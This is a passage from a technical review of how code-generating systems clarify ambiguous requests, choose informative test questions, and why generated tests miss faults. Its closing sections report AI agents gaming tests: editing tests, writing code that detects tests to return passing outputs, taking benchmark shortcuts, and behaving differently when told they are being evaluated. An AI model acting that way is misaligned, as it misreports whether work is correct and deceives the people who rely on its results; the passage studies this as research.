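The participants were also given requests rather than writing their own. The instructions for the underscore function already included "two sequences" and "a single underscore", which the original MBPP description leaves out, and participants could ask what a task meant. So the study shows that tests help people find the right program once they know what they want, but it provides little evidence about whether a test makes people notice that they haven't decided what they want.

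The groups were small and apparently unequal. If 15 people each used every assistant once, there should be 15 results per assistant, but neither 0.84 nor 0.64 matches a whole number of results out of 15. The two figures fit 11 of 13 and 11 of 17, and the mean times fit the same group sizes. No replication appears to have been published.

### What one wrong answer does

A correct program returns the correct output on every permitted input. If the user rejects a correct test, TiCoder discards every program that returns that output, including all the correct ones. Approving an incorrect test or supplying an incorrect output has the same effect. One participant gave 3 as the output for [1,2,4,6], where the correct output is 0. TiCoder then discarded every program that returns 0, so no correct program remained.

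Later answers cannot restore a correct program that a mistaken answer discarded. They may eliminate the wrong programs too, and the empty list then at least shows the user that something went wrong. But if a wrong program agrees with all the answers, TiCoder presents it as the one that fits. A wrongly approved test also causes problems after the session, because it stays with the code and any later correction to the code will fail the test.

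The risk grows with each question. Suppose the user gets each answer wrong with probability *e*, independently, and one wrong answer makes the task fail. After *m* questions, the simulated pass@1 is then multiplied by (1 − *e*)^*m*. The table gives the adjusted pass@1, in percent, for code-davinci-002 on MBPP with pass/fail answers.

| Wrong answers | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
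| None | 68 | 76 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| 2% | 67 | 73 | 75 | 75 | 74 |
| 5% | 65 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 63 |
| 10% | 62 | 62 | 58 | 53 | 48 |

For a user who is wrong 5% of the time, it is best to stop after two questions. If the user is wrong 10% of the time, five questions leave the model at 48%, where it started. The calculation is rough because people make most of their mistakes on unusual inputs, which are often the ones on which programs disagree.

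Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a test. Skipping a test, like answering "undefined", discards nothing, so the user loses only the time spent reading it. However, skipping helps only people who know they are unsure. Those who wrote 3 had probably overlooked the words "starting from 0" and may have felt quite confident.

Another remedy is to lower the weight of a program that disagrees with an answer instead of discarding it. If the system assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, it multiplies the weight of each program that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of each program that disagrees by 0.1. Suppose the user of the underscore function wrongly approves "aa_bb_cc". Program c2 then has nine times the weight of c3, but c3 is still in the list. One right answer about a similar string, such as "a_b_c", makes the two equal, and another puts c3 ahead.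 This approach requires extra questions and a reasonable estimate of how often people are wrong. Neither TiCoder paper tests it.

The system can also ask again when an answer eliminates nearly every candidate program or contradicts an earlier answer. Repeating the same question would catch a slip, but someone who has misread the task will probably give the same answer twice. Showing 0 and 3 side by side and asking which is right would be more useful, because the contrast draws attention to where the counting starts.

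### Newer models and successors

TiCoder needs programs that behave differently, but newer models often produce programs that all make the same mistake. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, repeatedly sampled programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. On more than 10% of the original MBPP tasks, all the samples behaved the same way and were wrong. On deliberately underspecified versions of the tasks, the rate reached more than 50%.

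In one example, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes returns the largest number, but the hidden tests require the largest whole number. Because the programs all behave the same, no test can distinguish between them, and every test scores 0.

Unlike ClarifyGPT, TiCoder keeps showing tests even when the programs agree. If a test contained a list such as [1, 2, 3.5], the user would see 3.5 as the proposed maximum and could reject it. The rejection would discard every program, a clear sign that the model has misread the request, and a system could then write new programs. But with all scores at 0, the ranking does not favour this list over [1, 2, 3], where both readings give 3.

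The generated tests may not include an input that distinguishes the possible interpretations of the request. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) used 40 small tasks, each with one undecided point and two reference programs that resolve it differently. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 43% of the sets contained no test that distinguished the two programs.

Mitsui instead has the model name the undecided points first, much as CONTRA does. For each point, the model writes two programs that are meant to differ only on that point and looks for an input for which their results differ. The user then chooses between the two results. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, the undecided point might be how to handle a negative radius. With a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. A radius of 3.5 would not resolve the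 question, since both programs return the same volume.

With either Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, the method found an input that separated the reference programs for 37 of the 40 tasks. After Mitsui excluded inputs that separated them for the wrong reason or were otherwise unusable, 34 remained for Sonnet 5 and 36 for GPT-5.5. A bad input, like a bad answer, can produce a test that rejects correct programs. In one task, about whether the digits after a decimal point count from 0 or 1, the two references differed on the chosen input only because one of them had a bug. The resulting test rejected ten correct programs when used as a check.

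The user's choice also serves as an instruction for later code. In 21 combinations of task and model where the model would normally have decided otherwise, the model followed the recorded choice on the chosen input in all 210 attempts. But the prompt included that input, and a written rule that explicitly covered the same case worked just as well. Mitsui did not compare the method with TiCoder or test it with real users.

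*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares TiCoder, run on current models, with a method that translates a generated program into structured English, highlights the lines that may not match the request, and asks the user about them. With GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the new method raised pass@1 from 29–73%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 65–94%. It did better than TiCoder both with simulated users and in a study with eight people.

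The comparison puts TiCoder at a disadvantage because it had only five programs and five tests per task instead of 100 and 50. The eight tasks in the user study were also ones the model had failed at first. If all five programs are wrong, TiCoder has no correct program to select, while Yuan and colleagues have the model repair the program after each answer. A version of TiCoder that wrote new programs to pass the approved tests might have done better.

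Their other objection would remain even then. Many of their tasks involve data analysis or finance, where outputs are often statistics that depend on a whole dataset. A user can see at once that [1,3,4] is the wrong list, but few people could look at a table of share prices and confirm that a trading strategy's average return should be 0.37%. Users could more easily answer a question in words, such as whether to skip days with missing prices.

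## Choosing the question that best separates the candidate programs

Users will answer only a few questions, so a system should ask the ones that rule out the most wrong programs. TiCoder does this for yes/no questions by preferring tests that split the candidate programs evenly. In the general problem, each candidate is weighted by the estimated probability that it is the program the user wants. The task is to find the input whose correct output would remove the most uncertainty about which program that is.

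### Finding inputs on which programs differ

The problem is older than language models. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) generates short programs from a fixed set of operations using a solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Given a program that fits the user's examples, the solver looks for another program that also fits them and an input on which the two programs produce different outputs. The user supplies the correct output for that input, which eliminates at least one of the programs. When the solver proves that no such input exists, all the remaining programs behave the same and the questions stop.

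A solver can do this for operations such as addition on fixed-length numbers, which have exact logical descriptions. Ordinary Python is much harder to describe this way, because it has loops of unknown length, large libraries and inputs such as nested records or images. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that constructing such an input to satisfy a logical condition is an open problem. Systems for Python, such as ClarifyGPT, therefore run sampled programs on sampled inputs and compare the outputs. Even if all the outputs agree, the programs may differ on an untested input.

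Even a small language can have too many programs to compare them all. In *Interactive Program Synthesis*, Le, Perelman and colleagues (2017) worked on FlashFill, the Excel feature that learns to transform text from examples. In systems of this kind, up to 10^50 programs can fit a user's examples. Le and colleagues sample 2,000 of them, group them by output and ask the user which output is right. To score a question, they find the most plausible program that fits each possible answer, then take the lowest of these plausibility values. A question therefore scores well only if every answer is believable. If no question scores above a threshold, the system asks nothing.

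Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, instead chose the input guaranteed to eliminate the most programs, whatever the user answers. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, independently worked on the same problem and chose the input whose answer would reveal the most information on average.

### Measuring what an answer reveals

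Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a given input, let *p*(*a*) be the total weight of the programs that return output *a*. The entropy of the answer is

*H*(answer) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the different outputs. It is zero if every program returns the same output.

The information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty about the program:

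gain = *H*(program) − *H*(program | answer) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | program).

The vertical bar means "once this is known". The two expressions are equal because learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the program by as much as learning the program would reduce uncertainty about the answer. If the user always answers correctly, the intended program determines the answer, so *H*(answer | program) is zero and the gain equals *H*(answer). The best question is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict, as Tiwari and colleagues conclude.

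For example, suppose a model has written eight equally likely programs for "remove duplicates". They differ in three ways:

- They keep one copy of each repeated number, or they remove every copy.
- They keep the original order, or they sort the result.
- Given an empty list, they return an empty list or Python's empty value, `None`.

Each combination occurs once. The table shows how many bits the user's answer provides for each of four inputs. The user writes the output when the question is open and judges one proposed output when it is yes/no.

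| Input | What the eight programs return | Open question | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] from all eight | 0 | 0 |
| A: [1,2,3,2,4] | [1,2,3,4] from four, [1,3,4] from four | 1 | 1 |
| B: [4,1,4,3,2] | [4,1,3,2], [1,2,3,4], [1,3,2] and [1,2,3] from two each | 2 | 0.81 |
| [] | [] from four, `None` from four | 1 | 1 |

Input B is the best choice for an open question, because any of its four outputs leaves only two programs. But if the system asks whether the output for B should be [1,3,2], two programs imply "yes" and six imply "no". The entropy is then

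−(2/8) log₂(2/8) − (6/8) log₂(6/8) ≈ 0.81 bits,

which is less than the 1 bit from a yes/no question about input A. The best input therefore depends on the form of the question. A different yes/no question about B, such as whether the output should contain a 4, would split the programs evenly and also provide 1 bit.

Picking one program out of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so it takes three yes/no questions. Two open questions, about B and the empty list, are enough here. When the programs are equally likely and none crashes, TiCoder's score ranks yes/no tests in the same order as entropy.

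Entropy and the worst-case rule of Ji and colleagues can select different inputs. Suppose that on another input, five of the eight programs agree and the other three each return something different. An open question about this input provides 1.55 bits and leaves 3.5 programs on average, compared with 1 bit and four programs for input A. But in the worst case it leaves five programs, compared with four for A, so the worst-case rule selects A.

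Both rules choose one question at a time, and the best single question does not always begin the shortest series of questions. But Tiwari and colleagues show that finding a plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Choosing greedily still often works well. For example, if the task is to find where a number belongs in a sorted list by asking whether it comes before a given position, the entropy rule always picks the middle position, which results in binary search, an optimal strategy.

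User errors reduce the information gain. If a yes/no question splits the programs evenly but the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, *H*(answer | program) is 0.47 bits and the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. A slightly less informative question may be better if users answer it more reliably.

### Information gain in code generation

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) tested the idea on programs written by language models. Its system samples several programs and has the model propose five questions. It then runs the programs to see how each would answer, and asks the question whose answers have the highest entropy. The system adds the user's answer to the prompt as a test, generates new programs, and discards any that fail it. TiCoder, by contrast, keeps choosing from its original set of programs.

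The experiments used 47 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming-competition problems. These tasks were chosen because their descriptions had no examples and GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini did not always solve them. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini's programs that passed the hidden tests, which was about 35% before any questions were asked.

| Questions | After one | After two | After four |
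|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, as the model proposed them | 53.9 | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Yes/no, chosen by information gain | 62.0 | 67.7 | 75.3 |
| Open, as the model proposed them | 59.2 | 68.8 | 75.1 |
| Open, chosen by information gain | 68.0 | 83.0 | 87.2 |

Two open questions chosen by information gain did better than four that the model proposed without selection. After four questions, choosing yes/no questions by information gain helped about as much as switching to open questions.

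Resolving ambiguity may be only part of the advantage of open questions. The answer to an open question always gives the model a correct worked example, whereas rejecting a proposed output only rules out that output. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that such examples can help even when the description is clear, because they make correct programs more likely.

On 48 HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o-mini started at about 71%, and choosing questions by information gain made much less difference. After four questions, the result was 81.5% rather than 79.6% with yes/no questions, and 83.8% rather than 83.5% with open questions. All the answers came from running a reference solution, so the experiment did not test whether people could supply them. Writing the output for a competition problem by hand can be as hard as solving the problem.

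### Choosing the weights

These calculations depend on how the system weights the programs. Suppose 95 of 100 generated programs keep one copy of each repeated number and five remove every copy. If every program counts equally, a question about this difference provides 0.29 bits, and the system may ask about sorting instead. If the two behaviours count equally, the same question provides 1 bit. Counting programs measures how often the model chooses a reading, which may be weak evidence of what this particular user wants. But counting behaviours gives a rare bug as much weight as a common reading.

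Kobalczyk and colleagues compared weightings in a game where a model had to identify an animal by asking ten yes/no questions. They scored the final guesses from 0 to 10 by how highly the model ranked the right animal. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 when the questions were chosen by giving equal weight to each animal it had listed, but 4.1 when they were chosen using its own probabilities, which was worse than the 4.9 it scored without any such calculation. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 with equal weights, 6.0 with its own probabilities, and 5.5 without the calculation.

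Tiwari and colleagues weight programs by a ranking designed for their language. They sample some programs from the top of the ranking and others at random, because the top programs may all be similar.

### When to stop asking

A system that stops asking questions when the remaining uncertainty is small may settle on the wrong program, or it may keep asking after it has found the right one. Tiwari and colleagues measured both errors on 791 text-transformation tasks with a simulated user.

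When the system considered nearly all the available inputs, it stopped with a wrong program only three times, but it asked 5,082 questions on which its current best program already gave the right output. When it grouped inputs by the form of their outputs and considered only a few from each group, it asked 276 such questions but stopped with a wrong program 193 times. Without automatic questions, the user had to find an input with a wrong output 4,840 times.

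A question about an output that is already right may still eliminate other programs, but the user sees only another request to confirm something correct. Tiwari and colleagues consider stopping too early the more serious error, because the user then has to find the remaining mistake or may accept a wrong program.

### Questions about a whole class of inputs

A person who answers an open question has to work out the entire output, including the parts on which all the candidates agree. Barnaby and colleagues avoid this with Socrates, a system that asks multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a class of inputs (a precondition) and offers several possible behaviours (postconditions).

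In one example, three programs each add a column to a table and fill it with the sum of two other columns. One program keeps every row, another removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and the third removes rows with a zero there. The question describes a table with two rows, with −1 and 0 in the first column. The user chooses whether the result should have both rows, only the row that starts with 0, or only the row that starts with −1. The options leave out the sums because all three programs compute the same ones.

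Socrates chooses its questions as follows:

1. It collects programs that fit the user's initial examples.
2. For each pair of programs, it works out conditions under which their outputs always differ.
3. It combines these into a precondition that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for length.
4. It groups the programs by their behaviour under this precondition, then merges the groups into a small number, usually three or four, of similar size.
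5. For each group, it looks for the shortest postcondition that is true of the programs in it and false of all the others.
6. GPT-4o translates the question and its options into English.
7. The user picks an option, and Socrates discards the programs in the other groups. It repeats the process until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

Merging the groups evenly, as the rule of Ji and colleagues does, protects against an unhelpful answer. If the largest group contains 40% of the programs, any answer eliminates at least 60%. Comparing pairs soon takes a lot of computation, since the average image-editing task has about 1,100 programs, or about 600,000 pairs. Socrates works with a random sample of programs in each round.

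Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, nested data records, image editing and image search, and it found the intended program every time. Methods that used questions about concrete inputs succeeded on 76–78% of the table and data-record tasks and 86% of the image tasks. The starting set always contained the intended program, and the simulated user always answered correctly. Most of the other methods' failures occurred because they compared programs only on a fixed list of inputs and returned one of those that agreed on the list, even if those programs differed on other inputs. The experiment therefore shows the value of reasoning about inputs beyond a fixed list, but it provides little evidence about the value of multiple-choice questions.

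In one study, 18 computer science students read a description of each task and saw an example, then answered either Socrates's questions or questions about concrete inputs.

| Task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, concrete inputs | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, concrete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Data records | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
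| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in time was significant only for tables. Some of the improvement may be luck, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a random table is almost never right. Students who had to inspect a photo often missed or misidentified objects, while Socrates described the relevant people and objects in words.

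An accuracy of 88.5% is still a problem for a system that permanently discards programs. Socrates asked roughly four questions in most kinds of task. If errors are independent, the chance of answering all four correctly is 0.885⁴, or about 61%. For questions about concrete inputs, it would be 17%.

Socrates also works only with a small language whose programs it can analyse logically, not with arbitrary Python. Multiple-choice questions do not require such a language, though. A system that runs ordinary programs could show all four outputs for input B and let the user pick one. This provides the same 2 bits as an open question, but the user only has to recognise the right list.

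Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2023) used this approach for database queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. A model takes a question in English and writes several candidate queries in SQL, the standard database language. Their system then searches for a small example database on which these queries tend to return different results, and people who cannot read SQL choose the appropriate result. On questions from Spider, a collection of questions paired with SQL queries, the non-programmers identified the right query about 75% of the time, matching the experts who originally wrote the queries. But the participants were interpreting other people's questions, so the study does not show how well they would judge results for their own requests.

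### Letting a model answer the questions

Some systems have a language model answer the questions instead of the user. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) groups candidate programs by their outputs on a few inputs and holds a tournament between the groups. For each pair of groups, the model is given the request, the inputs and both sets of outputs, and picks the set that fits the request better. The system keeps the group with the most wins. The model then proposes inputs on which programs in that group might differ, and the system runs the programs on them and holds another tournament if their outputs differ.

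In a tournament, the right group can lose a comparison because of a wrong answer and still have the most wins. The experiments needed an average of 25.7 queries per HumanEval task, far more than most users would answer. With o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge, pass@1 was on average 16.6 percentage points higher than with CodeT. When o1-mini both wrote and judged ten programs per task on LiveCodeBench, another collection of programming problems, pass@1 rose from 66.7% for its first program to 95.8%. These figures exclude tasks where the candidates were all right or all wrong.

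So a model can often pick out a correct program that it would not have offered first. But its answers contain no information about the user beyond the request, so in the formula their information gain about which reading this user intends is zero once the request is known. Two people who type "remove duplicates" and want different lists will get the same tournament, and at least one will get the wrong program. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen state that their method cannot get more information from the user.

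The method is therefore useful for finding bugs when the request is clear. A system could also use it to give less weight to programs that look buggy, then ask the user to choose between the remaining readings. This would work only if the model treated [1,3,4] as the result of a reasonable reading and not a bug.

### Learning rules about sequences of events

Candidates can also be formal specifications. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, learn rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. Their system starts with all formulas up to a certain size that agree with a set of labelled traces (sequences of events marked acceptable or unacceptable). It repeatedly compares its current formula with a rival, finds a trace on which they disagree and asks the user to label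 it. Either label eliminates one of the two formulas, and usually many others.

When it compared all rivals, the system found a formula equivalent to the intended one for all 36 test rules. It started with ten labelled random traces and, for rules over arbitrary sequences, needed an average of 6.2 more. For the largest rules, it considered an average of 3.9 million formulas and needed 20.9 labels in total. That total is plausible, because 22 yes/no answers can distinguish about 4.2 million possibilities, but many of the formulas were equivalent, so fewer labels might have been enough.

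Here, preferring traces that split the remaining formulas evenly reduced the average number of labels only slightly, from 16.2 when trying the smallest formulas first to 15.7. One reason may be that the random traces had already eliminated most candidates. The system also considered only one trace for each rival, so it may have missed better ones. Preferring even splits helped more when the system compared only three rivals in each round. For rules about simulated environments, successful runs rose from 40 to 64 out of 80.

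Roy and Huang also let the user give hints in words, for example that a required event is missing. Correct hints that restricted the search reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. But wrong hints used this way could exclude the intended rule, and success fell to between 54% and 74%, depending on the kind of hint and rule. When hints only changed the order in which the system considered formulas, wrong hints never prevented it from finding the rule. The simulated user labelled every trace correctly, so the experiments do not measure the effect of wrong labels.

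### Informative questions that don't help

All these calculations assume that one of the candidates is right. Suppose a user wants "remove duplicates" to keep one copy of each number in descending order, which none of the eight programs does. A system might ask these yes/no questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Programs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Should [1,2,3,2,4] give [1,2,3,4]? | No, it should give [4,3,2,1] | The four that remove every copy |
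| Should [4,1,4,3,2] give [1,3,2]? | No, it should give [4,3,2,1] | The two that also sort the result |
| Should [] give []? | Yes | One |

The system receives only the answers "no", "no" and "yes". It returns a program that removes every copy of a repeated number, although the user wanted to keep one copy and answered every question correctly. With an open question, the user would write [4,3,2,1], and the system could detect that no candidate program returns this. A "none of these" option would do the same for a multiple-choice question. With yes/no questions, the system can show the last remaining program's output on input A and ask the user to confirm it before finishing.

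Richter and Papadakis found that samples from one model often share the same mistake, so generating more programs doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Asking for variety may help. In the guessing game, telling GPT-3.5-turbo to list a "diverse and representative" set of animals made its samples more varied, especially when it listed only ten. Getting varied readings of a sentence is harder than getting varied animals, however, because the model may not detect that the sentence is ambiguous.

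An input can also separate the programs well but concern something the user doesn't care about. In the example, the empty list provides 1 bit, the same as input A. But a user may never have an empty list, while the treatment of repeated numbers determines whether data disappear. Entropy doesn't measure the harm a wrong choice would cause. The formula of Kobalczyk and colleagues subtracts a penalty for the effort of answering from the information gain, but their experiments used the same penalty for every question. A more useful rule would also estimate how much rework the answer is likely to save.

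How a system treats failures also matters. Tiwari and colleagues count every missing output as different from every other, so if three programs all return nothing for the text "uvw", that input's entropy is 1.6 bits instead of zero. Their inputs come from the user's own data, where a missing output probably means the programs fail on something they should handle. TiCoder, which generates its inputs, instead ignores crashes. Roy and Huang avoid some irrelevant questions by restricting traces to events that can happen in a given environment.

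Finally, a system has to write the programs before it can compare them. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat this work as negligible compared with the user's time, which is reasonable for short functions. But if an agent needs an hour to make a change to a large project, twenty versions take twenty agent-hours before the user sees a question. The versions may also differ in ways that no single input and output can show, such as how they store data. For larger tasks, it may take less work to identify undecided points first, as Mitsui does.

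## How code can pass its tests and still miss the request

A program can pass tests that the user has approved and still not do what the user wants. This can happen in three ways, illustrated here with a function that recognises leap years. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the same function to explain test oracles. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. In the table, `%` gives the remainder of a division.

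| Problem | Program | Tests, all of which pass | Wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | `year % 4 == 0` | 2023: false, 2024: true | 1900 |
| One model wrote tests and code | `year % 4 == 0` | 2024: true, 1900: true | 1900 |
| Code fitted to the tests | `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` | 2024: true, 1900: false | 2100 |

In the middle row, the model bases both its program and its test on the same wrong rule, that every fourth year is a leap year. In the last row, the tests are correct, but the program handles 1900 as a special case instead of implementing the rule behind it.

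### Too few inputs

Large, well-maintained projects have gaps in their tests too. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, made about 60,000 small alterations, such as changing a comparison, to code from 145 pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. Among the alterations they could test, the projects' own tests missed 41% in SciPy, 46% in Qiskit and 84% in pandas. Some of these may not have affected the program's behaviour, but for 17%, 19% and 61% of the alterations respectively, a model wrote a test that exposed a fault the project's tests had missed. The researchers chose pull requests that the existing tests did not fully cover, so these figures probably overstate the gaps in the projects as a whole.

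Property-based testing covers more inputs by generating them at random and checking a condition on the results. How well this works depends on the condition. Suppose the condition is that a year divisible by 100 but not by 400 is not a leap year. Only three years in every 400 test this condition, so a run with 100 random years misses all of them about 47% of the time. A better condition is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. Both programs in the table fail it wherever the 400 years start. However, someone has to think of such a condition and get the number right.

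Coding agents are not yet good at testing their own programs. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the compression format Zstandard under 26 different instructions about testing, ran each about 80 times per effort level, and scored the programs on hidden tests. Agents told to use property-based testing often checked something trivial, or generated random data that the program rejected as invalid. To test a feature that takes four streams of data, one agent supplied four identical streams, so the test could not detect a program that mixed them up. At the higher effort level, random testing did slightly better on average than formal methods, but agents given no instruction about testing also scored well above average.

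A test whose input triggers a fault can still miss it if the expected output is wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined generated tests for faulty model-written programs, keeping only the hardest faults to find. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour, the tests detected at most about 30% of them.

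### Tests and code from the same model

When models write tests, they get the expected output wrong more often than the input. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from task descriptions, then examined the incorrect tests by hand. On HumanEval, 88.89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11.11% had a bad input. Wrong outputs made up about 80% or more of the errors on the other six collections of tasks. The samples may have been small, since 88.89% is eight out of nine.

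A model that writes a test after seeing the program can take the expected output from the program instead of from the request. The test then records what the program does, whether or not that is right. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) reported that fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models generated tests from faulty code (*On the risk of coding before testing*, cited by Charoosaei and colleagues).

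In that study, five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for three collections of Python tasks. The researchers kept at most one faulty program per model and task, choosing the one whose fault was hardest to find. A generated test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests that the model wrote in a new session from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty program. Because the study left out programs that crashed or had obvious faults, neither figure shows how often such tests detect faults in ordinary code.

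Giving a model the description as well as the program made little difference, as tests written from both detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the program alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't help either. Nearly all the sets of tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference in faults detected comes from the expected outputs. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) had already found that incorrect code in the prompt leads to worse tests, though those tests also ran fewer lines, 87% compared with 97%.

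Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, seem to find the opposite. They gave two older models tests for 36 real Java bugs with the assertions removed, and asked the models to write new ones. When the models saw only the rest of the test, 41% of their assertions failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. The share rose to 54% when they also saw the whole buggy class. But the extra code mainly helped the models write assertions that compiled, and the share that did so rose from 49% to 76%. Of the assertions that compiled, about 83% were right without the code and 70% with it, although those that compiled without it may have been for easier bugs.

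A test that expects faulty behavior can also make the fault harder to remove. Charoosaei and colleagues took faults that the projects' own tests had missed and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. In one example from SciPy, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test passed only if the call raised that error.

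After as many as 49 later pull requests, 83–91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so, and most of the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code. A developer who fixes such a fault sees a test fail and has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong. The faults were artificial and the model was small, but test generators usually keep only tests that pass on the current code. Under that rule, no model, however capable, could contribute a test that reveals an existing fault.

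Writing the tests before the code prevents the code from influencing them. Even when MBPP descriptions were weakened to make them vague, tests written from the description alone detected 11–14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. But both kinds of tests missed most faults, and starting a new session does not change how the model interprets the request. A wrong test written first may also lead the agent to write wrong code. In Luu's experiment, where the same agent wrote both the tests and the code, instructing it to use test-driven development produced poor results.

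The tests can instead come from an independent source, but sources differ in how independent they are. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies, rank a separately developed program above a comparison of existing programs, and put agreement among programs from one model last. They base this ranking on reasoning, not measurement. Huang and colleagues use the weakest kind, checking each expected output against a program that the same model writes. With GPT-4.1-mini, this gave correct outputs for 58% of LiveCodeBench tests, compared with 46% for an earlier method. The check can catch a calculation error, but if the model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, both the expected output and the program will count 1900 as one.

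Checks can also come from a written requirement. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had five models write checks from the requirements for ten real bugs, without seeing the code. Four of the models wrote checks that agreed with the requirement 2–3 percentage points more often than with the program. The difference could not have been much larger, because the program and the requirement agreed on 96% of the cases. A person who has not seen the code, such as a user approving tests in TiCoder, is more independent than any of these sources, but has to spend time on every answer and will get some wrong.

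### Code fitted to the tests

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed every test but was useless. A test that read the data back later would presumably have caught this, so the tests again covered too little. But an ordinary bug escapes the tests only by chance, while an agent's efforts to meet a target may lead it directly to what the tests don't check.

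In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating the request. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests, and changed the tests to contradict the written request, so any program that passed violated the request. They told agents to follow the request, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

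GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when one expected output was altered. In another version, the tests contained both the original and the altered output, so no ordinary program could pass them, but GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the tests and returned whatever output would pass.

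These rates apply when an honest solution cannot pass the tests, which should be unusual. But one wrong expected output is enough to cause this, and Huang and colleagues found that wrong expected outputs are the most common error in generated tests.

Newer models appear to do this less, although the figures come from different tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that offer a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut about 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest, about 30%. The author calls the results tentative, and the rates may be too low, since on one task Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

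The simplest defence is to hide the tests, since an agent can't fit its code to values it hasn't seen. In ImpossibleBench, this brought the cheating rate close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised them.

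Hidden tests can also be unfair. An audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In some, the hidden tests enforced requirements that the request left out and that a programmer could not reasonably infer, so an agent could fail them without having done anything wrong.

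Changing the instructions has fewer drawbacks but works less reliably. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate on those SWE-bench tasks further, from 54% to 9%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 and requires someone to respond. Allowing resubmission after a failure raised the share of ordinary SWE-bench tasks that agents solved from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average violation rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

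### Tests for changes to existing code

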